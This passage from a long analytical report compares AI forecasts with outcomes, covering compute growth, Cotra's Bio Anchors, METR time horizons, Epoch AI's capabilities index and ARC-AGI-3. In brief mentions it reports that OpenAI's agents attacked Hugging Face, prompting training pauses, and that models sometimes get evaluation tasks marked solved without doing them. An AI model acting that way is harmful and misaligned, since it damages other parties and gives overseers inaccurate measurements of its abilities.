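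Todd started from his own forecasts and published the comparison in October 2026, before three of these four deadlines. That timing favours his conclusion, because a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as the quantity passes it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it could not yet be counted as a miss. The underestimates in the table are real, but counting in October overrepresents them.

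The time horizon forecast also depends on when people made it. If panellists answered in the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, most of them predicted a level for December that a model had already reached or was just reaching. In that case, their knowledge of current models was out of date, which a planner can correct by checking the latest measurements.

His explanation for his errors is closely related to the theory of trend breaks. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast halfway between the two. The faster rate continued. Averaging the two rates was still a sensible hedge at the time, and a single outcome doesn't show otherwise. He also made the simpler mistake of thinking of gains from low benchmark scores in percentage points instead of doublings.

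The largest surprise that Todd describes is hard to grade. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem around 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by December 2027. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. The question is technically still open because formal validation could take several years, but Todd treats his forecast as a bad miss. LEAP's version of the question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), also counts AI that "substantially assist[s]" in a solution, which is easier to achieve but requires more judgment to score.

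Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts or the public do. In early 2026, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found the best systems about level with superforecasters, though not clearly ahead. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, stresses that many of the panel's respondents thought a win would mean little. The human scores date from 2024, many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and developers enter so many systems that one may come out ahead by chance.

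### Predictions that ran ahead of events

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the first claim a little over seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It generously took the claim to concern Anthropic alone, since the claim would look substantially worse for the whole software industry. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic added to its products and tools. The share was near 90% on a minority of teams, and perhaps for the whole company if one counted single-use scripts.

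Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams". Redwood judged the prediction false, but expected it to come true after nine to fifteen months instead of three to six. A year after the original statement, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) called it more oversimplified than wrong. By then, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports, the head of Anthropic's coding product had said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Even if the prediction had clearly come true, planners would have learned less from it than it seems. Redwood guessed that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, partly because the tools make it easy to produce code of little value.

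Bolder predictions failed more clearly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, counts one hit and four misses among its settled predictions. The hit is the olympiad gold medal, and the misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate can't represent forecasters in general, or even these forecasters. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

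Todd's rule is that what company leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen. Calling this "only a little" too optimistic is fair for a six-month forecast, but a planner with a ten-year lead time has to know whether things typically happen up to a year later than leaders forecast or take up to three times as long. If Amodei forecasts something for five years from now, the delay would be at most one year in the first case and up to ten in the second. The short forecasts that have come due don't show which pattern holds.

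*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it includes interim numerical predictions. It describes AI systems taking over AI research and surpassing humans by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would take about 46 months and occur in early 2029. *Observer* reports that the scenario's writers moved their estimate of AGI's likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032.

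The 65% averages very different results. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the scenario. By September 2026 it was far ahead. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had projected for the largest AI company. The lowest score, 17%, was for *uplift*, or how much AI tools speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project says that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high, and that uplift only reached about that level by the end of the year. Part of the apparent slowness therefore comes from correcting the starting point. Todd cites a later estimate that puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

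The scenario also described the course of events its authors considered most likely. In this kind of forecast, the most likely date is earlier than the median because a long tail of late dates puts more than half of the probability after the peak. Its authors should therefore have expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario, and a score of 65% doesn't by itself make them poor forecasters. However, the first year tested mostly ordinary progress, and the 2025 measures could hardly test the scenario's most important claim, that AI research later speeds itself up.

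### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. How strongly this suggests that their AGI dates are also too late depends on how many independent surprises there have been and on what benchmarks measure.

Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey rise and fall together across models, perhaps because they reflect one underlying capability. If the correlation between five forecast errors is 0.6, the formula for averaging correlated errors implies that they carry about as much information as one and a half independent ones. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament are not independent of each other either.

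Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance to a fast view of AI, in which AGI arrives within ten years, and 70% to a slow view. A surprisingly high benchmark score has a 25% chance of occurring if the fast view is right and a 10% chance if the slow view is right. One such score would raise the probability of the fast view to 52%, and four independent scores would raise it to 94%. A planner who treated related benchmarks as independent evidence would therefore become almost certain on too little evidence.

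The planner should stay at 30% if the slow view also predicted high scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, an author of *AI 2027* whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much weight they give to benchmark progress. RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike real AI research on millions of lines of code. In Erdil's view, a model can score well on them and still be far from replacing researchers.

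The economic evidence is mixed. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that the predicted economic growth and job losses have not appeared. Todd also sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far. However, AI revenue has grown faster than even optimists expected, which is hard to explain if the models were improving only on tests.

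Past accuracy has not yet helped to decide whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast benchmark results slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. These findings don't make all long-range views equally credible. Scores on the tournament's many slow questions are a poor measure of how well participants understand AI, so the tournament could have missed a real link between that understanding and their long-range views.

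More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. An affirmation would favor the experts, who gave it nine times as much probability. If he doesn't affirm it, the result will be almost no evidence about which group to believe, because superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts 91%.

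## Growth of AI computing power: projections and outcomes

Many long-range AI forecasts start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Planners like this measure because outsiders can estimate it from physical facts and because it has grown steeply for more than a decade. Even so, some projections of it have been too high and others too low, and since 2025 it has become less clear what the number represents.

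### How to count the operations and split their growth

Researchers can estimate training compute from the model or from the hardware. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). To estimate from the hardware, researchers multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 100 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Leading developers keep most of these inputs secret, so outsiders often have to work from chip purchases and reported costs.

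Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The cost of a training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49, which multiply to 5.2. Cost depends on how much hardware is used and for how long. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which leaves a factor of 2.5 for hardware spending. The table shows what happens if hardware spending, run length or chip performance per dollar stops growing.

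| Scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 5.2× | 5.0 months | 740× |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.7× | 6.3 months | 190× |
| Chips stop improving per dollar | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 150× |
| Hardware spending stays flat | 2.1× | 11.3 months | 19× |

A year after training runs stopped getting longer, training compute would be only 29% below its previous trend. Estimates of the compute used in secret training runs have larger errors than that, so outsiders would not notice the slowdown at first.

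Planners can foresee this particular slowdown. Epoch AI considers training runs of more than a year unlikely, but on current trends runs would reach that length around 2029 (with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036). Anyone who extends the fivefold curve to 2032 without adjusting the other factors assumes that companies will by then spend almost three years training a single model.

### The 3.4-month doubling

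OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year and more than 300,000-fold in total. It advised preparing for systems far more capable than those of the time as long as the trend continued, but didn't date any prediction.

OpenAI's trend did not continue. Epoch AI later estimated that compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. Over seven years, compute would grow by a factor of about 27 million at OpenAI's rate and about 19,000 at Epoch AI's, a 1,400-fold difference.

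Some of this difference comes from the choice of data. OpenAI's data covered only 15 systems and ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that used an exceptional amount of compute for its time.

Within two months, Carey (2018) pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the growth rate was also unaffordable. If chips improve by half each year, compute can grow 11.5-fold a year only if spending grows almost eightfold. At that rate, the cost of a run would rise from $1 million to more than $1.5 trillion in seven years. Carey could therefore see from cost alone, without a statistical test, that the trend had to slow.

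### From compute to a date in the 2050s

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, written at Open Philanthropy in 2020, used a compute projection to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew the amount, so she combined several biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, into a probability distribution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute, given growth in spending, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms.

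A simplified calculation shows how the date is derived. It assumes that transformative AI needs a billion times the *effective compute* of the largest run of 2025, where effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Spending doubles every two years for sixteen years, until it reaches a ceiling set as a share of GDP (Cotra used 1%), and then grows with the economy at 3% a year. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and algorithms become 1.3 times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grows about 2.4-fold a year before the ceiling and 1.8-fold a year afterwards, and reaches the target around 2052.

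| Change to the simplified model | Target reached |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Spending reaches the same ceiling ten years sooner | Half a year earlier |
| Requirement is a thousand times lower | 2041 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2037 |

Faster spending growth hardly matters here because the spending ceiling stays the same, and cheaper chips and better algorithms still have to close the remaining gap in compute. In Cotra's full model, the chance of having enough compute by 2050 was about 46%.

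Cotra's compute forecast for 2025 was close to the outcome. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion and each dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶. It cost around $500 million, so Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated operations per dollar, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

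Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later blog review, attributes the late date to algorithmic efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it as directly. Later research found that measured efficiency gains vary about tenfold between tasks, with faster gains on hard tasks where many improvements remain.

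The total required for such a system is harder to judge, because nobody can check it until somebody builds one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biological comparisons have held up, partly because they fit a subjective impression of how far AI still has to go. The table shows that a thousandfold overestimate would also explain a ten-year delay. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

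### What the superforecasters expected

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament described in the previous section made predictions about several of the same inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's figures.

| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) |
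| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 1.6 years | 2–3.5 years |

The $35 million forecast was already too low in 2023, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Hadshar used. Grok 4 cost fourteen times as much. Growth of 3.5 times a year would have raised $35 million to about $120 million in 2025, which explains only part of the difference. Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of two.

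The long-range forecast was even less accurate. With a doubling time of 8.4 years, a cost of $35 million in 2024 would reach only about $300 million in 2050. xAI passed that level 25 years early. Many of the forecasters had estimated current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor, and some had used outdated chip prices. Cotra had instead asked how much companies would be willing to pay for such a valuable system, which gave her reason to expect steep growth.

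Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered these questions, and their faster figure for algorithmic progress concerned a narrow image-recognition test. But with their median answers, Cotra's model gives about a 20% chance of sufficient compute by 2050, and its median date for transformative AI moves much later, to around 2090. Slow spending growth accounts for more of this shift than any other input. Taking the median removed individual errors, but most of the panel assumed that spending would grow slowly, so the median reflected that assumption.

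### GPT-5 and the meaning of a training run

Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth, with a 90% range of four to six, which suggests a stable trend. Estimates for short periods are much less certain. When Epoch AI updated its earlier analysis in 2024, it put growth since February 2022 at 4.4 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 11.8. That range includes both a severe slowdown and a return to OpenAI's 2018 rate.

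In 2025, flagship models stopped following the earlier trend in training compute. Each whole-numbered GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less than GPT-4.5.

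The reason lies in how OpenAI divided training between two stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Post-training* then adjusts its behaviour, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers once used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From late 2024, new post-training methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Scaling these methods up to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and time than OpenAI could spare.

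A shift like this can first hide growth in training compute and then exaggerate it. Suppose pre-training stays at 100 units of compute while post-training starts at 1 and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites. The total is 101 at the start, 110 after four months, 200 after eight and 1,100 after twelve. It barely grows at first and then rises sharply, although post-training grows at a constant rate throughout. Epoch AI did not expect that rate to last much more than a year, and predicted that training compute would then return to its old trend.

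Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the largest training run grew fivefold, because no public estimates exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Fivefold growth would have taken the record to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, when Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative is asking forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and the question's rules cover the possibility that Epoch AI stops publishing estimates.

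The companies' total computing power shows no matching drop. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. It therefore grew about fourfold a year, including in 2025, when GPT-5 was released. The figure for a final training run leaves out experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Running finished models for customers (*inference*) also takes a growing amount.

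The metric therefore exaggerated the slowdown, though research computing may have slowed as well. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Adjusted for falling chip prices, that is about 2.7-fold growth, well below fivefold. These spending figures are rough, but they are a better guide to a company's research effort than the size of one training run. A utility needs to know the total number of chips, whatever they are used for.

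Even before GPT-5, the best models were no longer necessarily those from the largest training runs. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have increased compute 56-fold over that period.

### How long the money and the chips can last

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already changed abruptly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate would soon have been far too high.

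Leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 84% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total supply.

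Keeping up fourfold growth from that point would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year. Epoch AI expects that spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has dramatically accelerated the economy by then. The companies making most of these investments already spend most of their operating profits on them.

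Announced projects make continued growth over the next year or two fairly credible. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous year's amount, and it forecasts internally that its data-centre capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so work on the sites for 2028 needs to be under way now. Chip factories take longer, and Micron expects the first memory wafer from its plant near Syracuse in 2030, too late to relieve a shortage in 2028. The IEA estimates that grid bottlenecks could also delay a fifth of planned capacity. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, a sign that supply was already tight.

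If a financial limit stopped investment from growing, computing power would still increase, but much more slowly. Suppose the world's stock has just tripled from one unit to three, so that the year's purchases added two, and ignore chips that wear out. The same budget buys about three units in the next year, because chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, and the stock doubles to six. In the year after that, it grows to about 1.7 times that size.

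### How a slowdown would delay capability

Slower compute growth matters most to forecasters if it also slows progress in what AI can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models its effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The model assumes that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms requires experiments that also use compute. As ideas get harder to find, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows algorithmic progress too, and halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

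On a logarithmic scale, half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold growth. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would now double every fourteen. Going from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month would then take about seven and a half years instead of under four.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections as of 2025, which imply slower growth from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

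The evidence for the model is limited. Both compute and time horizons grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but many other possible causes of progress would have grown steadily too. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as their theory requires. This supports the first assumption but provides little evidence about the second. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from seven months to about ten. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research by replacing human researchers, which is the main way progress could accelerate while chip supply slows.

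### The training pauses of 2026

In all these projections, developers train the largest models they can afford, but in 2026 some chose to pause part of their training. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident of additional safeguards. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

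A two-week pause makes little difference, since compute that grows fivefold a year grows by only 6% in that time. An open-ended pause could matter more, but its length depends on safety findings, competitors and governments, and a growth curve fitted to years without pauses contains no information about any of them. Expert judgment did allow for the possibility. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists intentional slowdowns among the reasons participants gave in 2022 for expecting advanced AI later.

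*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreed limits on AI development, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. In the model, more capable AI also speeds up research, and without restrictions AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts in about 18 months. How much a pause delays this progress depends on whether companies keep installing chips.

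Under the same assumptions, suppose all capability research stops for the first twelve months while chip installation continues. Research then restarts at twice its original pace and reaches the end point in month 23, so the year-long pause delays it by only five months. If chip installation also stops growing for those twelve months, the delay is the full year. For a utility judging whether a pause will reduce electricity demand, cancelled chip orders and halted construction are therefore better evidence than an announcement that training has stopped.

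## Measured AI capability and the evidence for a change of pace

Training compute is only an input, so to find out whether AI progress has changed pace, researchers need a measure of what models can do that doesn't hit its maximum within a year or two. The two main measures are METR's task time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before. The implications for the next decade depend on which curve researchers fit to the data and on how well success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work.

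### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI model then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

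p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works on the tasks. On tasks they complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than people.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, and the same curve gives about two minutes at 95%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar because unreliability is these systems' main weakness. METR replies that measuring horizons at very high reliability would require many more short tasks, and that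 the results would be very sensitive to broken tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as contrived and the human sample as small and biased. The sample matters less for the trend. If the human times are all three times too long, every model's horizon is also three times too long, but the doubling time is unchanged. Contrived tasks are a more serious problem, because models may improve at a different rate on realistic ones.

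### Doubling times

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR added longer tasks and published three doubling times, each for a different starting year. The last two columns of the table show the horizons each doubling time would have predicted for two later models, starting from the one-hour horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
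|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold | 3.4 hours | 7 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 330-fold | 6 hours | 19 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 5,000-fold | 15 hours | 76 hours |
| Measured | | | 12 hours | About 40 hours |

People often round the doubling times in these trends to seven or four months. Over three years, doubling every seven months gives 35-fold growth, and doubling every four months gives 512-fold growth.

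The figure for Astra comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the earlier measurements. The trend since 2019 is clearly too slow to account for either model in the table.

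### Epoch AI's index

Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many of them into one scale. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, then choose the values that best reproduce the known scores:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

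A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models evaluated on different benchmarks can be compared through other models evaluated on both. The data cover 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as its capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, at roughly 15 points a year. The rate has hardly changed since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

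The index and the time horizon agree well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. Ho and colleagues' conversion, applied to the trend they measured in 2025, would have given a 50% horizon of about 27 hours for September 2026, not far below the reported 40 hours. But the two series cover many of the same models and skills, so they aren't independent evidence of a speed-up.

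The online essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If so, stretching any capability scale could make an acceleration appear or disappear. This is a problem for claims about "progress" in general, but less of one for a planner who needs to know when AI will pass a particular threshold, since that date is the same on any scale.

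Ho and colleagues also conclude that their framework can detect rapid accelerations. Whether it could do so in time depends on the size of the change and the scatter of the data. Suppose that new leading models typically land within 2 points of the trend line, and that a gap of 4 points is convincing. The 2024 change, from about 8 to 15 points a year, would open such a gap in seven months. A doubling from 15 to 30 points a year would now take about three months to open one, but an increase of only a fifth would take sixteen. These are the best cases, because they assume that the old trend is known exactly and that nobody has searched for the most suspicious date, which formal break tests have to correct for.

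### Four ways to continue the curve

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and fitted a single exponential with a doubling time of seven months. They expected AI to automate many month-long software tasks by 2030. If the horizon is now a working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month in spring 2027.

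*METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, instead splits the record into two exponentials, with growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. A doubling time of 3.6 months is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the second rate still fits well. The post also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow much faster than they do. The November update shows no slowdown yet, but the prediction also covers 2027.

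The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario used a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The reasoning is that someone who can manage a hundred-year project needs few new skills for a thousand-year one. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

A reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that GPT-5 had reached an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, while this curve implied four hours by the end of 2025. The reader doubted that any model would close the gap that year, and none did. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. The curve is now well ahead of actual models again. According to Naam, the scenario had AI completing tasks that take several months by now, while estimates for the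 best current models are around 30 to 40 hours.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fit an S-curve, which grows exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. They put its inflection point, where it reaches half its ceiling, at 6 June 2025. The leading models of that spring and summer had horizons of 92 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling would be about three to four hours. METR had published a horizon longer than that for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the paper's date, and it added Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, eleven days after that date.

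The fitting method explains part of this failure. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Under their method, a 20-minute error counts equally for a model with a one-minute horizon and one with a three-hour horizon, so a handful of recent models determine the curve. METR had rejected S-curves because the ceiling is almost impossible to estimate before growth slows.

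The second model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for its trained ability to reason step by step, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. An S-curve's percentage growth rate has halved by its inflection point, so the horizon's growth should have been slowing noticeably by mid-2026. The November figures don't support this either.

However, Ge and colleagues offer their curves as a warning about exponential forecasts rather than a rival forecast, and the warning still applies. If three technologies each contribute equally to growth and flatten one after another, the growth rate falls to two thirds of its initial value, then one third, then zero. It stays constant only if new technologies replace the exhausted ones, and nobody can tell from the horizon data whether they will arrive in time.

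### Progress or measurement error

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour horizon estimated for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, that range covers fifteen months of progress. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. The November update added much longer tasks, but changing the tasks also changes the results. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original set and 214 minutes on the January set.

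METR's correction in March 2026 mattered less. METR had made a mistake in *regularisation*, a technique that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. Fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress at the recent pace. If the whole reduction fell on the newest models, the 89-day doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days.

Cheating could have a larger effect. Models sometimes find a way to get a task marked as solved without doing it, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and decide how to score them. A model might pass 70% of ten-hour tasks if suspicious runs count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. With a curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, the model's horizon based on these tasks alone would be more than 40 hours in the first case and 10 hours in the second. In practice, results on other tasks would reduce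 the difference, but the scoring of a few runs can still make it look as if the pace of progress has changed.

The sharpest recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the AI has to work out. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026 and 30% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, while the other keeps it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher figure.

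The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months may reflect steady improvement rather than a sudden jump. On a scale like Epoch AI's, a steadily improving model's score stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly through the middle and then levels off near 100%. If the standard scores are treated as success rates, the natural logarithm of the odds rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July and 1.0 a month from July to September. That is close to a straight line, though three points can't establish a trend. By the same measure, changing the harness had about the same effect as six months of progress. Comparing the March score with 99.9% would therefore credit the model with gains that came from a more generous test.

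### Test tasks and real work

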